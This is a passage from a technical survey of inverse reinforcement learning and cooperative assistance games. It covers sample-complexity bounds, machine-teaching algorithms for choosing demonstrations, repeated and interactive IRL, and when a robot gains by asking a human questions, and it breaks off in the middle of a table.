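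*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines one optimal demonstrator with others who are worse by known amounts. If the sandwich-maker is perfect and the soup-maker loses at most 0.2, only 9.5% of the pairs remain. This smaller set is more useful, but the paper proves that estimating it takes more samples in general than learning from the optimal demonstrator alone. When the other demonstrators are close enough to optimal, sampling every state and action equally often is still the best possible strategy, up to the usual factors. *Reward Compatibility* extends its negative result to suboptimal demonstrators, so allowing for imperfection does not solve the problem of size either.

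### Which bounds are tightest

The bounds have different targets and different units, so a smaller number in one paper does not mean a better algorithm.

| Source | What the learner obtains | One sample | Samples grow roughly as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | A policy nearly as good as the human's, or better | A complete demonstration | ln(k) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) |
| Komanduru and Honorio | One reward that explains a known policy | An observed transition | n³ log(nk) / β² |
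| Metelli and colleagues | The feasible set | A simulator query | H²SA × (S + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* | The human's action in every state she visits | A complete demonstration | ln(S/δ) / p |
| *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* | Nearly the demonstrator's performance on single-step tasks | A question with a correct answer | Logarithm of the number of candidate rewards |

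The 2023 result is the tightest for the feasible set with a simulator, since its upper and lower bounds have the same rate. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) credits it with the first lower bound of this kind. Later work can still close the gap in the constants, or do better on problems easier than the worst case, which Metelli and colleagues list as an open question. For recordings, Zhao and colleagues come close to their own lower bound, but they use a different measure of accuracy. They complain that the field has no agreed measure, and give examples in which a method recovers the reward perfectly by an older measure but the resulting set is far from the true set by theirs.

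The robot in a CIRL game is in a better position than most of these learners because it knows the transition rule and has a prior over Θ rather than over all conceivable rewards. If Θ is finite, the two-hypothesis calculation describes its situation more closely than the bounds in the billions do.

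## How many demonstrations a teacher needs

A human who knows what the robot is trying to learn can show it the informative cases straight away, so the robot doesn't have to wait for them to come up.

Suppose a person accepts bread toasted for up to 120 seconds, and the robot knows only that her limit is a whole number of seconds from 1 to 300. If she judges slices toasted for random times, the robot needs 450 slices on average to be sure of the limit, because it must see her verdicts at both 120 and 121 seconds. A teacher who chooses the times needs only two slices, one toasted for 120 seconds, which she accepts, and one for 121, which she rejects.

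*Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) defines the teaching dimension as the smallest number of examples that teaches a given task to a given learner. This number depends on the learner as well as the task. A pragmatic robot that expects the human to demonstrate her limit needs only one slice.

Research on optimal teaching, also called machine teaching, looks for these smallest sets of examples to make learning efficient. In a CIRL game, by contrast, teaching is only a by-product of maximizing the shared reward, so the human stops teaching when a clearer lesson would lose more reward than it gains.

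### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a version of the game called apprenticeship CIRL. The human and the robot take turns acting during a learning phase, and then the robot acts alone during a deployment phase.

In the example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts out believing that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

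The robot gets no more evidence after the human's turn, and the reward is linear in θ, so the robot's best choice depends only on the mean m of its belief about θ. The expected reward is 90(1 − m) for staples, 90m for paperclips and 50 for the mixture. The mixture is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

A human who gives an isolated demonstration makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and makes 90 more. The 92 staples give a reward of 92(1 − θ), which averages 69 over that range. The paperclip case is symmetrical, so the expected total reward is 69.

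This human would make one of each only if θ were exactly 1/2, so a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each. A human who anticipates this has three options.

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446), and beats making two paperclips when θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). At θ = 0.49, a human who makes one of each instead of two staples gives up 0.02 of reward on her own items, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. The robot has no reason to change its responses when she follows this policy, so the two policies are best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify the pair as the optimal solution.

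The gain from teaching is 5 at θ = 1/2 and falls linearly to zero at each threshold. Its average is the area of a triangle with base 10/92 and height 5, which is 25/92, or about 0.27. Teaching therefore raises the expected total from 69 to 69.27, so isolated demonstration is provably suboptimal here, but only by 0.4%.

There was little to gain, because the pair would have earned only 69.28 even if the robot had known θ exactly. A single three-way signal captures 98% of the possible improvement. The size of the gain depends on the numbers in the example. If the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, the same calculation would give a gain of 2.4, or 3.5%.

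The example also shows that cooperative play differs from optimal teaching. Suppose the human divided the range into equal thirds and made one of each whenever θ fell in the middle third. Her action would carry 1.58 bits of information about θ, compared with 1.39 bits in the cooperative solution and 1 bit in an isolated demonstration. A teacher who wanted only to reduce the robot's uncertainty would choose this division. But the expected total would be 68.1, which is worse than not teaching, because the robot would make the mixture too often.

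### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

The office example is small enough to solve by trying every possibility. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate rule for a human whose robot runs ordinary IRL. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ that only the human knows. The robot looks for weights that would lead a person to produce the feature totals it has observed. The human should therefore produce totals close to those the robot would expect from someone with her weights.

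Write φ(τ) for the feature totals of a path τ, and φ_θ for the average totals that the robot expects under θ. The human picks the path that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward she earns while demonstrating. The second, weighted by η, is a penalty for misleading the robot. Ideally the penalty would be the reward the robot later loses through its mistaken estimate, but that takes a long time to compute, so they use the distance between feature totals instead.

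For example, suppose a map has two good spots, worth 1 and 0.8 per unit of time, and the robot expects a slightly erratic human to spend 55% of her time at the better spot and 45% at the other. An efficient human spends all her time at the better spot, so the robot concludes that the other is worth much less than it is. Under the rule with η = 1, ignoring travel time, she spends 60% of her time at the better spot and 40% at the other. She earns 0.92 per unit of time instead of 1, but the robot learns that both spots are good.

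Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in simulation. In the first half of each game, the human steered a robot around a grid, starting from the centre. In the second half, the robot started from a random position and acted alone. The reward had either 3 or 10 features. The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights and tested both kinds of demonstration on each. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that allows for mistakes in the demonstrations.

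Instructive demonstrations did better than efficient ones on all three measures: the reward that the robot lost, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the behaviour that each would produce. The differences were statistically significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. In the illustrated example, the efficient human goes straight to the highest peak and stays there, so the robot learns where that peak is and little else. The instructive human visits both high areas.

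A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. The robot's losses were smallest when it expected moderate competence. It learns nothing from the demonstrations if it expects random behaviour. If it expects perfection, it predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the human can't show it which one is right.

The simulated human knew exactly how the robot would learn, which a real human would not. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first released in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people do change their demonstrations when they teach, and that standard IRL algorithms learn better from these demonstrations.

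### Choosing demonstrations by what they rule out

The instructive rule makes one demonstration more useful, but it doesn't determine how many the robot needs. Machine teaching for IRL addresses that question by working out which rewards each demonstration rules out.

Let w be the unknown feature weights, and let μ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals that follow when the human takes action a in state s and then continues with her usual policy. If she is optimal and takes a, the robot learns that

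w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every alternative b. Each inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't try to teach w itself. Their target is the feasible set, here all the weights that make the human's whole policy optimal.

They illustrate it with a world of six cells.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
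| Goal (white) | Grey | White |
| White | White | White |

The human moves one cell at a time, and γ = 0.9. From the top right she could reach the goal in two moves through the grey cell, but she takes the four-move detour along the bottom row. Let w₀ be the reward for being in a white cell and w₁ the reward for a grey one. The detour is at least as good as the short cut if

w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀,

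which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2.539 × w₀. Her policy also implies that w₀ is not positive, since otherwise she would stay away from the goal and go on collecting reward. Grey must therefore cost at least 2.539 times as much as white.

The robot learns both inequalities from one demonstration that starts in the top right. If she starts from the bottom right, it learns only that grey is no better than white, because the routes through the grey cell and around it are equally long. It might then infer a reward of −1 for white and −2 for grey. Starting from the top right, it would cut through the grey cell, which she would never do.

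The teaching dimension of this task is therefore one demonstration. If each demonstration started at random in one of the five cells outside the goal, the learner would need five demonstrations on average to see one that started in the top right.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012) proposed the earliest algorithm for choosing such demonstrations. As Brown and Niekum describe it, the teacher draws random weights between −1 and 1 and counts how many are still consistent with the demonstrations so far. She adds whichever demonstration leaves the fewest. In the six-cell world, a demonstration starting in the bottom right leaves 12.5% of the weights and one starting in the top right leaves 4.9%, so she picks the top right.

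Counting random points becomes unreliable when there are many features, because hardly any points fall in the remaining region. The method also fails when two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both. The robot then learns that two weighted sums are exactly equal. Random points almost never satisfy this equality, so the teacher concludes that no uncertainty is left and stops, even if she has shown nothing about other parts of the task.

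Brown and Niekum avoid counting points by turning the problem into set cover, where the goal is to include every item on a list using as few sets as possible.

1. Compute the human's optimal policy, and list the inequalities that define the set of weights that make it optimal.
2. Remove every inequality that follows from the others.
3. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities it reveals.
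4. Choose the demonstration that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

In the six-cell world, step 2 leaves two inequalities, and the demonstration from the top right covers both.

A greedy teacher does not always find the smallest set of demonstrations. If the three responses in the six-preference game were demonstrations, the teacher would use all three, although two are enough.

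Brown and Niekum describe their algorithm as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations. That factor normally describes how much a fixed number of greedy choices covers compared with the best possible choices, as in the repeated assistance game. To cover all n inequalities, the greedy teacher may need up to about ln(n) times the minimum number of demonstrations. For example, in the general covering problem with 30 items, a greedy algorithm can choose four sets when two would cover every item.

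The comparison of the two algorithms used 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each example was a single state and the correct action in it.

| Method | Examples chosen | States where the robot then acts wrongly | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 second |

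The set-cover teacher uses more examples than the older method, which stopped too soon and so underestimated how many the task requires. The set-cover teacher needs about 10,000 times less computing time, and the robot makes fewer mistakes later. About 17 examples is still modest for a world of 81 cells, since the robot learns the right action almost everywhere after seeing it in a fifth of them.

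The guarantee holds for several common IRL methods, provided the demonstrations contain no errors. The teacher must know the true reward, the environment, the robot's features, and the fact that the robot treats every demonstrated action as optimal.

A robot can learn still more from a teacher's examples if it takes into account that she is choosing them. Brown and Niekum built such a robot by adding a term to the usual likelihood. For each candidate reward, the robot works out how informative the best demonstrations would have been if that reward were true, and gives the candidate less weight if the actual demonstrations are less informative. For example, it could give less weight to a high penalty for grey because the teacher never started in the top right. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, Brown and Niekum's robot learned faster than an ordinary Bayesian robot from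 the same demonstrations.

### Teachers who watch the learner

The set-cover teacher plans all its demonstrations in advance. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a teacher who checks what the learner can do before picking the next demonstration.

Their learner keeps a current estimate of the weights, w, and adjusts it after each demonstration:

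w′ = w − c × (μ_learner − μ_demo),

where c is a step size, μ_learner is the feature totals the learner would have produced from the same starting point, and μ_demo is what the teacher produced. If the learner drives over grass more often than the teacher does, its weight for grass goes down. An "omniscient" teacher knows w, c and the target weights. She works out where each possible demonstration would move w and gives the one that brings it closest to the target.

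Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that this teacher needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε) to bring the learner's total reward within ε of her own. Making ε ten times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of demonstrations, whereas it multiplies the number by 100 under the bounds for passive learners that grow as 1/ε².

The theorem requires that the learner's features can express a good enough policy and that the teacher always has a demonstration that moves w almost straight towards the target. The limit on sideways movement depends on ε. With γ = 0.95, eight features, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, it is less than 10⁻²¹ per step, and no realistic collection of demonstrations is that precise. This condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the experiments are a better guide to what such a teacher can do.

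The experiments used a driving simulator with 40 lanes of eight types. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, and had to learn about grass, pedestrians and a lane reserved for cars with several passengers. The learner's weights reached their target much faster with the omniscient teacher than with a teacher who picked demonstrations at random.

A "black-box" teacher, who did not know how the learner updated its weights, did almost as well as the omniscient teacher. She tested the learner after every five demonstrations and then demonstrated in the lane where it was losing the most reward. On the reserved lane she did better than the omniscient teacher, because she directly targeted the largest loss. Her method needs 200 test drives for every five demonstrations, since the learner drives each of the 40 lanes five times per round.

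The black-box teacher failed when the learner could not represent what she wanted. In another experiment, driving in the reserved lane was good unless police were present. A learner that adds up separate weights for "reserved lane" and "police" cannot express this, because the value of one depends on the other. The teacher saw that the learner kept making mistakes about that lane and demonstrated it repeatedly, which left the learner worse off overall than random demonstrations did. The problem disappeared once the learner's reward function included squared terms.

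### When the teacher is wrong about the learner

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyses this kind of mismatch. Its simplest example is a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell.

An optimal teacher walks to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 per step. The learner sees only how often she was in the middle, so it could match her equally well by walking to the left-hand end, where it would earn −0.75. It is safer here for her to deliberately do worse by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. She then earns 0.25, and the learner earns at least −0.25 if it matches her.

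Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a number between 0 and 1 called the teaching risk. They scale the true weight vector to length 1 and take the length of the part that the learner's features miss. In the example, the learner sees only a cell whose weight is 0, so the risk is 1. If the teacher gives it a sensor for the right-hand cell, the risk falls to 0.77, and adding a second sensor for the left-hand cell lowers it to 0.45.

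If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it has, the true rewards they earn differ by at most the teaching risk times the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. More demonstrations don't lower the risk, because the learner sees them all through the same incomplete features. Haug and colleagues therefore have the teacher add features one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the risk most. In their simulations, this worked consistently better than adding features at random. The learner often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is often loose.

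This failure cannot occur inside a CIRL game, because by definition both players have the same Θ and the same reward function apart from θ. If a designer leaves the relevant feature out of Θ, the game they have built differs from the one the human is playing.

A lesson can also fail because the learner has different abilities. Lopes and Melo consider a teacher with a class of IRL learners who share a reward but not a model of the world. They prove that one set of demonstrations cannot teach everyone exactly unless the same policy is optimal for every learner. In one example, people learn to brush their teeth, and one of them cannot hold the brush and the toothpaste at once. That person needs a different order of steps and would learn the wrong thing from a demonstration suited to the others. Their algorithm shows the whole class the demonstrations that suit everyone and gives the rest individually.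 This cut the teacher's effort by 11% in the toothbrushing task and by 30% in randomly generated tasks.

### Teaching in more than one environment

Some gaps in what a demonstration teaches come from its setting. The human who always makes a sandwich could show that she also likes soup by putting out only one unit of bread and making soup.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two environments share a reward function, but the second allows a trade-off between features that never arises in the first. Then even unlimited feedback in the first environment fails to rule out at least one wrong reward function that feedback in the second would rule out.

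The algorithm extends set cover to two levels. It first picks environments greedily until together they can reveal every available inequality, and then picks the feedback to give in each. Besides giving demonstrations, the teacher can compare two paths, correct a path or press an emergency stop.

The best kind of feedback depends on the amount. With five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate rewards, because each one implies that many alternatives are worse. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most. A demonstration shows only that the best path is better than the others, while comparisons can also rank two bad paths.

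Larian and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 grids with the same reward, holding back ten to test whether the robot's learning generalized. With every type of feedback, the robot had no loss on the unseen grids. Robots given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did substantially worse. When teaching by demonstration, the algorithm used only about four of the grids on average. Results were similar in a world with lava, where the remaining loss was close to zero.

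All of this assumes a teacher who never makes mistakes and knows the true reward and every training environment in detail. Ordinary people would need help to teach this way. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) addresses that problem. Its hypotheses are that guidance based on machine teaching improves people's lessons and that the improvement carries over to a second skill.

### Bounds for the full game

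None of these results bounds the number of demonstrations needed in a full CIRL game. They measure how many examples a learner needs to reach a good enough policy, and they assume that teaching is separate from doing the task. In a CIRL game, the human's actions also help complete the task, and the robot acts while it learns.

With |Aᴴ| actions to choose from, a sequence of k actions can distinguish at most |Aᴴ|ᵏ values of θ, which sets a lower limit on how many actions it takes to identify θ exactly. Identifying one of ten recipes with four actions to choose from takes at least two actions. For 10⁴⁰⁰ possible Minecraft houses and 20,000 actions to choose from, it takes at least 94. Reaching this minimum would require both players to share a perfect code, and the actions used to signal θ might not help build the house.

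But good play may not require the robot to identify θ. The paperclip robot never learns θ exactly, and the pair still gets 98% of the available gain from one demonstration. A useful bound for the full game would therefore limit how much reward the players lose while the robot is unsure of θ. Fern and colleagues' entropy bound does this, but it applies to a human with fixed habits who doesn't try to teach.

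## What the robot gains by acting, asking and choosing tasks

A robot that has only seen a human make sandwiches can test whether she also likes soup by putting out a single unit of bread and watching what she makes, rather than waiting for her to show it. It can also choose which tasks to watch, change the conditions she acts under, or ask her a question.

### A binary search over tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot that works for the same human on a series of tasks. Her reward in each task is θ + R, where θ is common to all tasks and R is specific to that task. The robot knows R but not θ. For a self-driving car, R might reward finishing a parallel-parking manoeuvre, while θ covers courtesies such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

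No single task can identify θ, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Observing behaviour in every possible task would remove almost all of this ambiguity. Amin and colleagues prove that two values of θ lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by the same constant in every state, and adding such a constant never changes a decision.

If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Suppose soup is worth 0.3 to the human and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot knows only that soup's value is between −1 and 1. In each task, it adds a bonus or penalty to soup and observes whether the human makes soup.

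| Bonus or penalty on soup | What she does | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes soup | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | Does nothing | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | Makes soup | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| −0.375 | Does nothing | 0.25 to 0.375 |

Each task halves the range, so after n tasks the midpoint is within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. Seven tasks bring the error below 0.01. The number of demonstrations needed for error ε grows as log(1/ε), while many bounds for passive learners grow as 1/ε².

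The number of states does not appear in this bound only because each demonstration shows what the human would do in every state. In the proof, she can stay in any state or move to a reference state worth 0, so the robot can run a separate search for each state at the same time. With 100 states, seven demonstrations contain 693 separate choices.

The search also needs a human who never errs, because one wrong choice permanently confines it to the wrong half. She must weigh the robot's bonuses on the same scale as her own preferences. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly longer proof avoids bonuses by using a robot that changes only the environment, as it does when it puts out one unit of bread.

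### Tasks the robot does not choose

Most robots can't choose their tasks. In a second version of the problem, "nature" picks the tasks, possibly in the least helpful order, and the robot proposes a policy for each. If the proposal is worse than the best policy by more than ε, it counts as a mistake and the human demonstrates the best policy.

The aim is now to make few mistakes, whether or not the robot learns θ. For example, if every task is to make a sandwich, the robot can make one mistake and copy the human from then on.

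With d unknown reward weights, the algorithm of Amin and colleagues makes at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however many tasks it faces. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065.

In the proof, the robot keeps an ellipsoid containing every value of θ that is still possible, and acts as though the centre were the true value. When it makes a mistake, the human's policy is better than the robot's by more than ε under the true θ. But the human's policy is no better under the centre, because the robot chose the best policy for that value. Comparing the two policies therefore lets the robot make a flat cut through the centre and know which side contains the true θ. It discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

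The new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one, by a standard result. With ten weights, each mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume. No cut removes a value within ε/2 of the true θ, so the ellipsoid can't shrink below a certain volume, and the number of mistakes is finite.

Amin and colleagues also prove that every method must make on the order of d × log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary tests one weight at a time and sets the task reward so that any choice has an even chance of being wrong. For ten weights and ε = 0.1, this forces only about a dozen mistakes, so a much better algorithm may be possible.

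The upper bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen. A robot that has worked for years without a mistake can still make one the first time it gets a new kind of task.

It also assumes that the human shows her whole policy. If she shows only single runs, the robot must average a batch of them before each cut, and the bound grows by a further factor of about 1/ε². Amin and colleagues have her start each run from the state where the robot went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state and could be useless for correcting the mistake.

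### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

A robot that doesn't know its environment can misread what the human does, so it has to explore. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, four paths lead to different objects. A human who prefers treasure to a carrot might still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach.

Their algorithm, AceIRL, works in rounds.

1. Estimate the environment and the human's policy from the samples so far, and compute how wrong the inferred reward could be for each state and action. This margin shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n visits.
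2. Discard policies that are clearly worse than the best one under the current estimate.
3. Choose the exploration policy that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the policies that are left.
4. Explore for a set number of episodes, recording what happens and what the human recommends, and repeat until the possible error is small enough.

In the worst case, the number of samples AceIRL needs grows at the same rate as for a learner that can query a simulator about any state. A second bound on this number is lower when the human's best action is clearly better than the alternatives. Lindner and colleagues tested the algorithm with a simulated human and counted the samples needed to bring the loss below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies.

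| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 |
| Greedy exploration | 24,180 | 16,240 |
| AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 |
| Uniform queries to a simulator | 1,900 | 1,980 |

The greedy version explores whatever is currently most uncertain, even on a path that no good policy would take. In Four Paths, it did worse than random exploration. AceIRL lost most of its advantage when it explored for 200 episodes between updates instead of 50. In small random environments, it was no better than random exploration.

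Most of these samples teach the robot about the environment, which a robot in a CIRL game already knows, so it would save much less by exploring this way.

### Changing what the human faces

When a human and a robot act in the same world, the robot's policy helps determine which choices the human faces. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) bases a learning method on this. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds. In the paper's main example, the two move a cart through a grid of locked rooms. The human steers and knows where three rewards are. The robot doesn't know where they are, but at each step it unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, so its policy determines the maze the human has to solve.

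If the robot could create any environment, then for every reward function there would be one environment in which the human's optimal response fits only that reward, up to a change of scale and an added constant. For example, suppose getting nothing is worth 0 to the human and a sandwich is worth 1, and the robot offers her a choice between soup and a 30% chance of a sandwich. If she is willing to take either, soup must be worth exactly 0.3.

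But the robot had to guess 0.3 to offer that choice. The theorem therefore shows that the robot can check a guess in one episode, which is much easier than finding the right one. Kleine Büning and colleagues use the following procedure to find it.

1. List the inequalities that the reward must satisfy for all the human's responses so far to be optimal.
2. Pick a reward that satisfies them, using linear programming with a randomly chosen objective.
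3. Compute the best joint policy for that reward and commit to the robot's half.
4. Observe her response, add the new inequalities, and repeat.

The robot always does what would be best under some reward that fits the evidence, and never acts only to explore. If its guess about the reward is wrong, the human's response may reveal the error. The theorem establishes that average regret converges to zero if the human responds optimally, breaks ties at random, and can expose every harmful guess through her responses, but it doesn't establish how fast.

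The last condition can fail in a kitchen where the robot alone decides which dish is possible. Suppose the human likes both soup and sandwiches but prefers soup. Whichever dish the robot guesses she prefers, it makes only that dish possible, and she makes it. Her response never contradicts the guess, so the robot goes on switching between the two dishes forever. It can learn which dish she prefers only if it lets her choose between them.

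In simulations of the maze and of random environments with 200 states, the robot's regret fell after a few episodes below that of standard IRL, which used the human's responses to only one robot policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues also tested a Bayesian version with a Boltzmann-rational human, whose β the robot had to infer along with the reward. More runs in the same maze improved the robot's estimate, but runs in new mazes improved it much more. These results are averages over only five or ten repetitions, and no people took part.

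### When a question pays

Asking is often the quickest way to learn a preference, but it takes up the human's time. In the lunch example for REVOIR, the right dish was worth 1 and a question cost 0.2, so asking earned 0.8. Suppose now that her answers are always right, that the wrong dish is worth 0, and that the robot believes with probability b that she wants soup. Without asking, it makes the likelier dish and earns max(b, 1 − b) on average, so the question is worth asking only while

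max(b, 1 − b) < 0.8,

which means that b lies between 0.2 and 0.8. At b = 0.7 the question gains 0.1, at b = 0.8 it gains nothing, and at b = 0.9 it loses 0.1. For any cost c below one half, the limits are c and 1 − c.

The limits move when the details change.

| Change to the example | Asking pays while b is between |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Her answer is right only 90% of the time | 0.3 and 0.7 |
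| Soup is worth 0.5 to her when she wants a sandwich | 0.2 and 0.6 |
| One answer settles the next ten meals | 0.02 and 0.98 |

In the third row, soup becomes the safer guess, so the robot stops asking sooner as its belief moves towards soup. The last row assumes the robot would otherwise learn nothing between meals. It shows why a question about a lasting preference can be worth asking even when the robot is fairly sure of the answer.

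The robot can learn what the human wants by watching instead of asking. Suppose the human wants a sandwich every day and chooses at random among the suitable first ingredients. Each first ingredient other than tomatoes multiplies the robot's odds on a sandwich by 3/2. If the robot starts at even odds, the probability it assigns to a sandwich rises to 0.60, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84 after one, two, three and four such meals. After the fourth, a question with a penalty of 0.2 is no longer worth asking if its answer affects only the next meal. Before that, the robot has to weigh the penalty for asking against the meals it might get wrong while it watches.

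### Learning and acting at the same time

Many reward-learning systems work in two phases. The robot first gathers evidence and fixes an estimate of the reward, then acts on that estimate. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, argues for combining the phases, as a CIRL game does. A robot that can mix learning and acting can still do all its learning first, so its best policy can't be worse. The argument for combining the phases is that the best policy is often better, for three reasons.

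First, the robot can wait to see whether an answer matters. Suppose the bread has a 10% chance of running short, and if it does, knowing whether she would accept soup raises the expected reward by 0.4. Asking lowers the reward by 0.1. Asking in advance therefore changes the expected reward by 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.06, so a robot that can only ask in advance should not ask. A robot that can wait asks only if the bread runs short, which raises the expected reward by 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.03.

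The robot can also put off steps it can't undo. In the two-dish kitchen, tomatoes spoil a sandwich, but both dishes contain meat, so the robot can add the meat at once and keep the choice of dish open. If it had to spend a step learning before it touched any food, either dish would be ready a step later and worth 0.857 instead of 0.9025.

Finally, the robot can keep learning from what the human does while they work. Suppose she takes her first ingredient as though she were cooking alone, and the robot can watch her before deciding whether to ask. One time in six she takes tomatoes, and the robot no longer needs to ask. The other five times it asks, which reduces its reward by 0.2. Its expected reward is 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 0.83, compared with 0.8 for asking straight away. If watching delayed the meal by a step, the expected reward would fall to 0.79 and the robot should ask first.

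A robot with a fixed estimate ignores this later evidence, including corrections. The Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, lowered a whole wall after the human broke one block. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) applies the same idea to an adviser that leaves the decisions to a person. The paper says the combined approach reduces uncertainty about the person's reward and biases where the adviser's own decisions depend on it.

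A robot can learn about a human's preferences before it sees her do anything. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, observes that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If every knife in a kitchen is in a block, the robot can infer that it should leave them there, a preference that a person might forget to mention. Used alone, this evidence leads the robot to infer a reward that favours the kitchen's current state too strongly. Shah therefore treats it as a prior belief, which the robot updates when it interacts with the human.

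The main objection to joining the phases is that the robot's policy becomes much harder to compute. A two-phase robot faces an ordinary MDP once it has fixed its estimate, whereas the combined problem is a POMDP. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, one of the inventors of the assistive bandit recalls that solving for the robot's best policy was the hard part.

The combined approach is therefore only sure to have this advantage under its optimal policy, and an approximate planner may lose some or all of it. Looking one question ahead, as REVOIR does, takes little computation, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the same question might be worth more later.

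### Asking real people

A person's answers may also depend on when the robot asks. Newman (2024) argues for learning preferences during the task, because questions about imagined situations are burdensome to answer, may produce answers that don't match what people want while doing the task, and miss preferences that change as the work goes on.

A popular kind of question asks a person which of two possible behaviours is better. Answering is easier than giving a demonstration, but *Learning Preferences* (2022) points out that each comparison carries little information, since the robot sees one choice instead of an action at every step. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so identifying one of ten recipes takes at least four comparisons, and identifying one of the 10⁴⁰⁰ Minecraft houses takes at least 1,329. *Learning Preferences* addresses this with active learning, in which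 the robot picks the comparisons it expects to learn most from.

More recent work combines several kinds of feedback. In an article based on a 2025 AAAI talk, Bıyık describes methods that let people without special training adapt a robot's behaviour through comparisons, rankings, ratings, ordinary language, demonstrations and interventions to correct the robot. These methods again use active learning to reduce the amount of data needed.

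Asking matters most when a mistake would be permanent. Most regret guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the learner can recover from any error, so they don't cover a robot that might burn down the kitchen while learning to cook. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell drop that assumption and let the learner ask for help in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025). They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in their setting also has regret that grows more slowly than time in any MDP. They describe this as the first such guarantee for MDPs in general.

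## Cooperative solutions and standard inverse reinforcement learning compared

The case for the cooperative approach over standard IRL depends on four claims: that watching a human act alone leaves the robot unsure of the reward, that she can be more informative without giving up much reward, that the robot will interpret her correctly, and that real people teach. Simulations of small games support the first two claims, but the evidence on the last two is thinner and more mixed.

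### Isolated behaviour leaves the robot unsure

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. If the robot gives the sandwich probability p and soup probability 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 at even odds and 0 when the robot is certain. The information in the human's action is the average amount by which the action lowers the entropy.

In the two-dish kitchen, the isolated human chooses a suitable first ingredient at random, from all three when making soup and from bread and meat when making a sandwich.

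| Her first action | Probability | Robot's belief in the sandwich | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
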